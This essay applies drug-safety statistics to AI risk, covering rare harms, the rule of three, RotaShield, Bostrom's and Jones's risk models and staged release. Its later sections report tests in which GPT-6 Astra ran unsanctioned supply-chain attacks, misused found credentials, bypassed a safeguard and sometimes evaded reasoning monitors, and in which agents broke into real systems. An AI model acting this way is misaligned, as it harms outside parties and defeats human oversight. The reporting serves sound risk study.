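When each harm affects only one user, total benefit and total harm both grow in proportion to the number of users, so adding users changes how many people get hurt but not whether the product is worthwhile. At a billion chatbot sessions a day, a harm that occurs once in 10 million sessions would happen about 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. A company that ran a million test sessions before release would have a 90% chance of never seeing it.

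Precautions also cost less per harm prevented when a product is used more. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves that rate. At a billion sessions a day, it prevents about 18,000 cases a year, at roughly $5,500 each. At a million sessions a day, it prevents 18, at $5.5 million each. A company with a huge user base can therefore have good reason to pay for a safeguard that a small competitor would sensibly skip.

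OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million weekly users, even these small percentages come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

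Some people in any large population would be suicidal even if chatbots did not exist, so the 1.2 million figure does not measure how many people ChatGPT harms. A hospital's emergency department also sees many suicidal people every week without having made them suicidal. ChatGPT's effect is the difference between what happens to these people with it and what would have happened without it, and that effect could be good or bad. If bad replies led to the deaths of one in 10,000 of them in a given week, 120 people would die. If good replies also saved two in 10,000 that week, ChatGPT would on balance have saved 120 lives. OpenAI's percentages are equally consistent with both cases.

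The 0.15% figure is also uncertain. OpenAI explains that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.1%, or 800,000 people a week.

OpenAI's test scores are not enough to calculate how many people its models harm. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 model gave responses that met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people gives 108,000 bad conversations a week, but that figure is probably too high because OpenAI chose test conversations in which models were likely to fail. A response that falls short of the standard also need not injure anyone. OpenAI estimates that such responses fell by 65% in actual use, but measuring how many people this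 kept from harm would require comparing what happened to similar users before and after the change.

### When one user can ruin it for everyone

Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot does not destroy the benefit that other users get from it. Someone who uses a model to start a pandemic might. Suppose each user gains b, and each independently has a small probability q of causing a disaster that wipes out everyone's gain. The chance that nobody does so is (1 − q)^N, so the expected value is

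N × b × (1 − q)^N.

Each new user adds b but also puts the gains of all existing users at risk. While N is small, those gains are small. Once N passes about 1/q, the expected loss from adding another user exceeds b, and the total expected value starts to fall.

In the table below, q is one in a million, and the values are multiples of one user's benefit. The last column is for a different disaster, which does a fixed harm of 2 million times b, can happen only once, and leaves users with the benefits they already have.

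| Users | Chance of disaster | Expected value if everyone's benefit is lost | Expected value if the loss is a fixed 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 999 | −999 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 90,000 | −90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 368,000 | −264,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 86% | 271,000 | 271,000 |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% | 34,000 | 3,013,000 |

When the disaster takes away everyone's benefit, the best number of users is a million, and a release to five million is worth less than a release to 100,000. Expanding a release can therefore do harm overall even if a smaller expansion was beneficial. This undermines the common argument that, because teachers and textbooks already spread dangerous knowledge without catastrophe, a model that spreads it further must be acceptable too. If vetting made each user ten times less likely to cause the disaster, the best number of users would rise to 10 million.

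With a fixed loss, the peak disappears. A small release has a negative expected value, because each user adds a benefit of b and an expected loss of about 2b. A very large release has a positive expected value, because the disaster can happen only once while the benefits keep growing. If the disaster could happen repeatedly, each user would lose b on average at every scale. If it destroyed everyone's benefits and also caused a fixed loss L, the best number of users would be 1/q − L/b. With q at one in a million, that number would be zero if L were at least a million times b. The right formula for an AI release therefore depends on what the disaster would destroy and whether it could recur.

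The expected benefit peaks at a million users, where the chance of losing everything is 63%. Stopping there is the best choice only for someone who cares solely about the average result, and most people would stop at far fewer users.

### An estimate for open-weight models

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considered models that could give people with basic technical training significant help with biological weapons. Anthropic had just said that it could not rule this out for its Claude Opus 4. Greenblatt estimated that releasing such models with open weights would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world in which no company publishes such weights and closed models have good safeguards.

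Most of that number comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Greenblatt takes Covid's toll as about 30 million and thinks the releases would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000, so reaching 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.33% a year, or some pandemics much worse than Covid. Greenblatt does expect a few extreme events to account for much of the harm, and he calls the estimate quite uncertain. The estimate depends mostly on how many people would both want to cause a pandemic and be competent enough to try. One commenter objected that terrorists have long had cheap ways of doing great damage and have rarely used them.

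At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion annually. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, since the same model could be available without them. On those grounds alone, releasing the weights would be a mistake.

Yet he concludes that the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because open weights let outside researchers study how to keep later, more powerful systems under control and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. To make up for 100,000 deaths, a year of open releases would need to reduce that toll by only one part in 16,000. Someone who expected 1.6 million deaths from later AI systems would need a reduction of one part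 in 16, which is hard to believe.

Greenblatt's result depends much more on his view of later AI than on anything about biological weapons. It also holds only if open weights reduce the later risk. He concedes that open weights could help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad on balance. A commenter pointed out that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and worked mostly with smaller ones. If small models provide most of the research benefit, a company could publish those and keep the dangerous ones closed.

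Greenblatt does not campaign for these releases, which he says would impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He would change his mind about models that could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive on their own. His case would also be weaker if researchers had better access to closed models. His best-supported recommendations are for precautions. He suggests that removing virology data from training might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. By his estimate, halving the risk would save 50,000 expected lives a year, and this would be worth doing whether or not he is right about later AI.

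A drug regulator would find this calculation strange because it justifies deaths among the general public now by what researchers may learn about preventing later deaths from a different product. Drug trials also expose people to risk to gain knowledge, but the volunteers have agreed to it.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Opponents of building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, often liken it to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die before long anyway. Everyone now alive will otherwise die of something, and Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could cure disease and ageing.

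His simplest model compares never launching a superintelligence with launching one immediately. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, people would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x is below about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

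The 97% limit therefore comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years and from counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount future years at 3% a year, the same comparison gives a limit of about 44%, because centuries of extra life then count for little.

When safety research is making progress, a limited delay is usually better than launching immediately or never launching. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Another year's delay lowers the risk by two percentage points. But one person in forty dies during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch. These avoidable deaths, 2% of the population, cancel the gain, so waiting longer is no better once the risk is around 20%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and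 nine years if it starts at 50%. In both cases, the risk at launch is about 19%.

If research makes no progress and the risk is 50%, then without discounting the best choice is to launch at once, while with a 3% discount rate it is never to launch. Nobody has measured the risk or the rate of progress. A surgeon can quote a death rate from records of earlier operations, but there are no earlier launches to count.

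In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic complained that the conclusion depends on this assumption and that readers would miss how much. One reply was that governments usually decide on a still narrower basis, since they care little even about living foreigners. Governments do decide this way, but that does not make it right. Bostrom notes that when future generations count, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper's support for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances.

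The surgery comparison also leaves out the risk to other people. A heart patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life, while a launch would put everyone at risk at once, including people who would rather have waited. If it failed, nobody would be left to do better next time.

### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of ending humanity. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Another year of AI is worth its risk as long as

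δ × v ≤ g.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is roughly 6. He assumes that AI would bring growth of 10% a year, a deliberately generous figure that is five times the American average. If the yearly risk of extinction, δ, is 2%, then δ × v is 12%, which is more than the growth rate, so society should not use the AI at all. If the risk is 1%, δ × v is 6%, and society should go ahead.

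How long the AI should run depends on how quickly v rises as people get richer. Jones describes this with a parameter γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, however rich people already are. The best choice is then to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, rich people gain much less from further riches and have more to lose, so the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. Jones admits that his yearly risks are "completely made up", and doubling one of them changes the best choice when γ is 1 from 40 years to none.

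His second model calculates the largest one-time chance of extinction worth accepting, rather than assuming a level of risk. The baseline is an ordinary future with 2% growth and a yearly death rate of 1%.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

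When γ is 2 or 3, unlimited wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth does, because the good that consumption can do a person is limited. Longer life, by contrast, directly offsets the chance of an early death, so its benefit doesn't depend on the diminishing value of money. Bostrom's 97% also comes from longer life, but with a much larger gain in lifespan. In his model, doubling a 40-year life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%, and Jones gets the same figure for a doubling of lifespan when future years are not discounted.

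In Jones's model, greater concern for the future makes people more cautious only if AI does not change death rates. With unlimited consumption and γ at 3, putting much more weight on the future lowers the acceptable extinction risk from 2.6% to 0.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 27% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. Users of the model have to judge how likely these medical breakthroughs are, and the breakthroughs are at least as speculative as extinction.

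In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones lists what his model leaves out, including safety research, which might make it best to wait. The model also treats a one in ten chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten, and many people would disagree. The calculations are also difficult to check. Tom Houlden (2024) added the option of a pause in an extension of the model, also titled *The AI Dilemma*, and in August 2025 he reported an error in his code. The corrected version shows that a pause is the best choice for some settings that his original table got wrong.

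Estimates of how much to spend on prevention are more consistent. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value US policymakers place on avoiding a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over twenty years, that amount could justify spending 5% of national output annually, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios he tried, it was worth spending at least 1% of output a year, even for someone who cared nothing for future generations.

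## Finding and counting rare harms

The calculations so far have assumed that the harm rates are known. Before approval, a drug company has to estimate them from its trials, which are usually too small to measure rare harms. For a drug that people take for years, international guidelines ask for safety data on about 1,500 people, of whom only a few hundred need to take it for six months or more. If the migraine drug kills one patient in 50,000, there is a 97% chance that none of those 1,500 people will die of it.

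### The rule of three

Even a trial with no cases of a harm puts a limit on how common the harm can be. Suppose each of n people independently has a probability p of suffering it. The chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

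p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n people take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the company can be 95% confident that the harm's rate is below about 3 in n. With 3,000 people, the limit is 1 in 1,000, and with 1,500 it is 1 in 500. To rule out a death rate above 1 in 50,000 with the same confidence, the company would need 150,000 people to take the drug without a single death.

The same rule applies to AI tests. A million test sessions without a failure exclude a rate above 3 in a million. At a billion sessions a day, there could still be up to 3,000 failures a day.

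The rule assumes that the people in the trial resemble the people who will use the product. It also works best for a harm that hardly anyone suffers without the drug. If untreated people also suffer the harm, researchers have to compare treated and untreated groups, which requires many more volunteers. Suppose one untreated person in 1,000 has a stroke during the trial and the drug doubles that risk. With 3,000 people in each group, researchers would expect three strokes in the untreated group and six in the treated group, a difference that often arises by chance. They would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

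### RotaShield and its successors

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the 1990s it sent more than 50,000 American children to hospital each year, but killed only a few dozen of them. Worldwide it killed about half a million children a year. RotaShield, made by Wyeth-Lederle, was the first rotavirus vaccine on the American market.

The warning sign appeared in the trials before licensing. Intussusception, a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, developed in 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. Doctors can often clear the blockage with an enema, but some infants need surgery, and without treatment the condition can be fatal.

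The rate was more than twice as high in the vaccinated group, but there were only six cases. Since 68% of the infants had received the vaccine, a split at least that uneven would occur about 39% of the time even if the vaccine were harmless. The FDA licensed RotaShield in August 1998 with intussusception on the label as a possible side effect, and officials planned to watch for it.

By 7 July 1999, the American reporting system for vaccine injuries had received 15 reports of intussusception after about 1.5 million doses. Twelve of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. At the ordinary rate, about 15 infants would have developed the condition in that week by coincidence, so the reports did not exceed the expected number. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, and 13 of the 15 cases had followed the first of the three doses, which coincidence would not explain. Early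 data from Minnesota and from a Californian health plan also pointed to an increase. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors in mid-July to stop using the vaccine, and the company withdrew it in October.

CDC investigators then compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not. Between 3 and 14 days after the first dose, the risk was about 22 times the normal level. They estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated, and the accepted estimate in later reviews was about one in 10,000. At those rates, the vaccine would be expected to cause only one or two cases in the original trials.

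The makers of the next two vaccines therefore ran far larger trials. Merck enrolled more than 68,000 infants to test RotaTeq, and GlaxoSmithKline enrolled more than 63,000 to test Rotarix. Neither trial found an increase in intussusception. None of the roughly 34,000 infants who received RotaTeq developed it in the six weeks after the first dose. By the rule of three, that excludes a rate above about one in 11,000, so the trial was only just large enough to rule out a risk like RotaShield's.

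Even these trials did not detect that both vaccines cause intussusception. Surveillance after the vaccines went on sale showed that they cause it in roughly one infant in 20,000 to one in 100,000. American officials continued to recommend the vaccines because they keep tens of thousands of children out of hospital each year.

The caution also delayed a replacement for RotaShield, which had been off the American market for more than six years when RotaTeq reached it in 2006. Worldwide, rotavirus was killing about one in every 260 children born. A vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would have saved about 19 children for each bowel obstruction it caused, so the American decision was a poor guide for countries where the disease was often fatal.

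### Reports, denominators and health records

Post-market surveillance means collecting reports and data on harms after a product goes on sale. Its oldest form is the spontaneous report, which a doctor, patient or company sends to the regulator after an adverse event. These reports are cheap to collect and can come from anyone who uses the drug. They work best for harms so unusual that a doctor immediately suspects the drug, such as clots combined with low platelets after the AstraZeneca vaccine.

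Regulators cannot calculate the rate of a harm from reports alone. Fifty reports of liver failure might come from 5,000 patients or from five million, and the regulator often has only a rough idea of how many people took the medicine. It also does not know how many cases doctors never reported. Publicity can multiply the reports in a week while the true rate stays the same.

Analysts partly get around the missing denominator by comparing reports about one drug with reports about others. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about the migraine drug, of which 20 concern liver failure, and a million reports about all other drugs, of which 2,000 concern liver failure. Liver failure then makes up 2% of reports for the migraine drug and 0.2% for the others. The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second, which here is 10. A common rule of thumb is to look more closely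 when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests that the difference is not just chance.

The ratio measures reporting, which is only loosely related to risk. If a television programme about the migraine drug prompted 9,000 extra reports of headaches, the share of liver failure would fall to 0.2% and the ratio to 1, so the warning would disappear even though the number of liver failures was the same. Reports are also weak evidence when a drug somewhat increases the risk of a common event, as the painkiller rofecoxib did with heart attacks.

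Active surveillance avoids much of this by searching health records. The FDA's Sentinel system uses insurance claims and medical records covering many millions of people. Investigators can count how many people took a drug and how many of them later fell ill, whether or not anyone suspected a connection. For vaccines, they can also compare the weeks just after an injection with other weeks for the same child, so that lasting differences between children don't distort the result. But they still have to wait until enough people have used the product, and they can find only harms that were recorded.

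Regulators also ask companies for further studies as part of an approval, but companies finish many of these studies late or never. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of 85 such commitments for new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 and submitted another eight for review, which left 51, or three in five, unfinished. This happened even though drug companies have good reason to keep the FDA's goodwill, since they will need its approval for their next products. A promise to study a rare harm later is therefore a weak reason to release a product now.

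### Forecasting failures from small tests

Unlike a drug company, an AI developer can run the same test on the same subject thousands of times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used such repeated runs to forecast failures that had not yet occurred in testing.

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 different prompts asking for dangerous instructions, and the model refuses every time. Because a model's replies vary at random, a prompt that was refused once might still succeed on one attempt in 500. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sending the prompt many times, or sometimes calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. They can then see which of the refused prompts came close to succeeding.

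As people send more prompts, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise in a fairly regular way. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. For large n, −log Q(n) shrinks as a power of n, so a plot of −log(−log Q(n)) against log n is close to a straight line. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

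If the worst of 100 prompts produces a dangerous reply one time in a million and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in a thousand, −log Q has halved, where Q is the probability of a dangerous reply. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 will produce a dangerous reply about 3% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 18% of the time. Developers could therefore predict a serious failure from a test of 1,000 prompts even if the test produced no dangerous replies.

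To check the method, the team generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

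A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest ones, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer overconfident. When the team forecast how many prompts would succeed more often than a set threshold, the new method was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and the simpler method by a factor of thousands.

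Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team counted any reply that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of its attempts. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions that offered a model a chance to gain power or avoid shutdown, though the model might act differently in a real task.

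Many small probabilities can add up to a large risk. If people send 100,000 prompts and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does so is 86%. A developer that looked only for prompts that reliably produce dangerous instructions would miss this risk.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many prompts as they started with, while the public sends billions. They expect the trend to continue, but nobody has checked it at that scale. A larger problem is that they drew both sets of prompts from the same source. An attacker who learns from each refusal will send different prompts from those in the test, so the forecast may not apply to the people it matters most to stop.

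### Simulated use and the Astra results

Developers can reduce this problem by testing a model on tasks like those it will be used for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

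Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks, or about one task in 1,600 for Astra and one in 740 for Sol. Astra's flagged actions included reading private messages with a credential it had come across and bypassing a safeguard on a live system. Astra was flagged less often overall, but more often than Sol for searching for credentials. By the rule of three, something that never happened in the simulation could still happen as often as once in 18,000 tasks.

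The UK AI Security Institute published a very different result on 28 September 2026, in the post *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. The institute gave models a security test in a simulated environment and watched whether they attacked software projects outside the test. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

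The 29.2% is more than 400 times the rate of flags in OpenAI's simulation. Astra also did better than Sol in one test and much worse in the other. Both results can be correct because the tests measured different things. OpenAI counted many kinds of misbehaviour across ordinary coding work. AISI used what it had learned from earlier incidents to set up a situation in which one particular kind was likely, and it switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

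Converting a test rate into a rate in use requires multiplying at least three numbers: the share of real tasks that resemble the test, the rate of misbehaviour in those tasks, and the chance that the safeguards miss it. The institute measured only the second, which was 0.292 for Astra. Suppose one task in 100,000 gives Astra a similar opportunity and the filters miss one attack in ten. The rate in use would be 0.00001 × 0.292 × 0.1, or about one task in 3.4 million. If one task in 1,000 were similar and the filters missed half the attacks, it would be about one in 7,000.

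Even that number may not hold in real use. The institute's main worry was that Astra might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. A model that believes a test is a game may attack more readily than it would in real use, while one that suspects it is being tested may be more careful. The instructions also affected Astra's behaviour. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. When the institute rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

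The result is alarming evidence of what Astra can do and of what it will sometimes try without its safeguards. The institute thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The result is also good evidence that the filters are needed, since a fault in them could expose this behaviour.

A perfect test score needs equally careful interpretation. The institute later found that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than intended. But the institute noted that a bigger computing budget or a human helper could improve the models' results. Such tests can therefore overstate the danger in some ways and understate it in others, and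 these errors may not cancel out.

### Counting AI incidents

For released AI models, the equivalent of an adverse event report is an incident report. Carpenter and Ezell note that in 2023 a US government advisory committee called for an adverse event reporting system for AI, with the FDA's system as a reference point. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report the most serious safety incidents to the state, but this requirement doesn't cover most harms to ordinary users.

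Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on news reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), is only about the model's launch. Another from four days later, OECD's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), covers both the model's hacking ability and a complaint that it had cited too little earlier work in mathematics. An AI system wrote both summaries, and the OECD warns readers not to take them as its official view.

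A drug regulator expects a usable report to identify at least a patient, a suspected drug, an adverse event and the person who reported it. The two Astra entries identify no injured person. A yearly count of the entries would measure how much newspapers had written about AI, and perhaps little about how often it had hurt anyone.

AISI gave a much more useful account of an incident in its own testing, because it reported the number of runs and the kind of test. It had run seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, and found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. OpenAI adds that the agents had live internet access, with the usual filters disabled, and that nobody had told them explicitly how they could use it. AISI thinks this may have contributed to the incident.

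Most incidents become known without such a denominator. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a breach in July 2026, and OpenAI later confirmed that agents from one of its internal tests were responsible. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics. The number of similar intrusions that went unnoticed is unknown, as is the number of intussusception cases that doctors failed to report.

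AI developers have an advantage over drug regulators because they can count almost every session on their own services, but they seldom learn what happened to users afterwards. Hospital staff see the injury but may not know that a chatbot was involved. Reliably measuring rates of harm to users would require linking company and hospital records, and many people would object to sharing their private conversations for that purpose.

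A company can come closer to active surveillance for harms that occur during the session. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra in which the model can operate other tools, and its monitors examine the model's written reasoning, among other things. But Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and when testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. If a later model evaded monitors without being told to, the number of recorded incidents could fall while the true number rose. Liver tests don't have this problem, because a damaged liver releases the same enzymes into the blood whether or not a doctor is looking for them.

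### Products that change and users who search

Drug regulators can combine thousands of reports, and compare this year's patients with last year's, because every tablet contains the same molecule. AI models, however, are altered all the time by developers and their customers, who train them further, connect them to new tools or change their instructions. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator then has to judge how far a finding about one version applies to another. Strictly, the count of uses in the rule of three restarts at zero after every update, although most of the old evidence may still be useful after a small change.

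Another benefit is that developers can often train a model to stop a particular failure within weeks, whereas Wyeth-Lederle could not remove the bowel risk from RotaShield. But developers can do this only for failures that somebody has found. Kelsey did not foresee thalidomide's birth defects, and the institute's test for Astra relied on earlier incidents. The institute describes spotting new kinds of failure as an urgent and unsolved problem.

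Rare side effects occur more or less at random among patients. Some people look for ways to abuse opioids, but patients don't try to trigger a rare side effect such as liver failure. An attacker can try thousands of prompts on an AI model to find one that produces a harmful response.

In one set of tests, OpenAI hid malicious instructions in material that a model would read during a task. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 98% chance against its predecessor. With 1,000 attempts, the chance against Astra would be 88%. Real attempts are not independent. The same trick may fail every time, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than these estimates.

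For an accidental harm, a failure rate of 0.21% means about one user in 500 is affected. For a deliberate attack, the rate mainly determines how many attempts the attacker needs, and a company can make that number harder to reach by limiting attempts and closing suspicious accounts. Anyone who finds a working attack can also publish it, and a failure that was one in a million during testing can then happen as often as people copy the attack.

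## Staged release and withdrawal

Because tests before release miss some rare harms, regulators and developers also try to limit how many people a product can hurt before anyone notices. Staged release means giving a product to successively larger groups and deciding at each step whether to continue, stop or reverse. The law requires drug companies to work this way, while AI developers mostly choose their own steps.

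### Clinical trial phases

Before anyone takes a new drug, the company tests it in the laboratory and on animals. In the United States, the company then sends the results to the FDA, which has 30 days to object before the first human trial begins. The typical trial sizes below come from the FDA's public guide to drug development.

| Phase | Who takes the drug | What the company learns | What allows the next step |
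|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers | How the body handles the drug and what dose people tolerate | A tolerable dose that might plausibly work |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work, and its common side effects | Enough sign of benefit to justify a large trial |
| III | About 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether the drug works better than a placebo or an existing treatment, and its less common side effects | The regulator's judgement that benefits outweigh risks |
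| IV | Patients in ordinary care, after approval | Rare or delayed harms, and effects in people the trials left out | None, but the regulator can restrict or withdraw the drug |

The FDA roughly estimates that about 70% of drugs pass Phase I, a third of those pass Phase II, and just over a quarter of those pass Phase III. So of every 100 drugs that enter human trials, about 77 fail before being tested on more than a few hundred people each.

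The same idea applies within a phase. In London in 2006, doctors gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men about ten minutes apart. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that animals had tolerated, but all six suffered organ failure, though they survived. The reaction began within about an hour and a half, so if the doctors had waited until that evening to inject the second man, the other five would probably have escaped it. European regulators later advised companies to treat one volunteer first and then wait before treating the next.

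### Approval on weaker evidence

Patients with a fatal disease may not live to see the end of a Phase III trial. During the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval, which allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure, a laboratory result or other sign, such as a smaller tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit. The European Union's conditional marketing authorisation is similar. It must be renewed each year, and the company has to supply the missing evidence. The EU first authorised AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine this way.

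Whether early approval does more good than harm depends partly on how quickly the regulator withdraws drugs that fail. Suppose a drug has a one in three chance of working. If it works, it saves 1,000 lives a year, and if it doesn't, its side effects kill 300 people a year. Approving it four years early saves 1,333 lives on average. If the regulator withdraws a failed drug after four years, the average loss is 800 lives. If withdrawal takes twelve years, the average loss is 2,400 lives, which is more than early approval saves.

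A drug given accelerated approval can stay on the market for twelve years before the approval is withdrawn. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, and the agency withdrew the approval in 2023. By then, Congress had given the agency faster procedures for withdrawing approvals and the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

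### Elevidys

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. Many can no longer walk by their early teens. Elevidys, a one-time gene therapy from the American company Sarepta, uses a modified virus to carry instructions for a shortened version of the muscle protein that patients lack.

The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2023 for children aged four and five because the treatment raised levels of the shortened protein, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta could be ‘potential turnaround story’ with catalysts lined up into 2027*. In June 2024 it gave full approval for older patients who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. The trial behind the full approval had missed its main goal after one year, though some secondary measures looked better.

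In March 2025 a boy who had received Elevidys died of liver failure, and in June a second patient died, also after liver damage (BioSpace, *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment*). Neither could walk. In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all US shipments. The company first refused, then agreed. About a week later the agency recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk. In November it added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about serious liver injury and death, and limited the treatment to patients aged four or over who could walk.

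The FDA could end the general halt quickly because the known deaths occurred in a group that doctors can easily identify. Doctors set the dose by body weight, so older and heavier patients get more of the virus, which may partly explain why the deaths occurred in that group. Resuming was still risky, because the absence of deaths among patients who could walk did not prove the treatment was safe for them.

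Late in 2026, Elevidys was still on sale under the narrower label. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) reported sales of $83.5 million in the third quarter, down from $102 million in the first. The company says that over the three years after treatment, treated patients declined 70% to 73% more slowly than untreated patients on two tests of movement. But Sarepta gave the treatment to the trial's placebo group after the first year, so the untreated patients came from outside the trial and may have differed in other ways.

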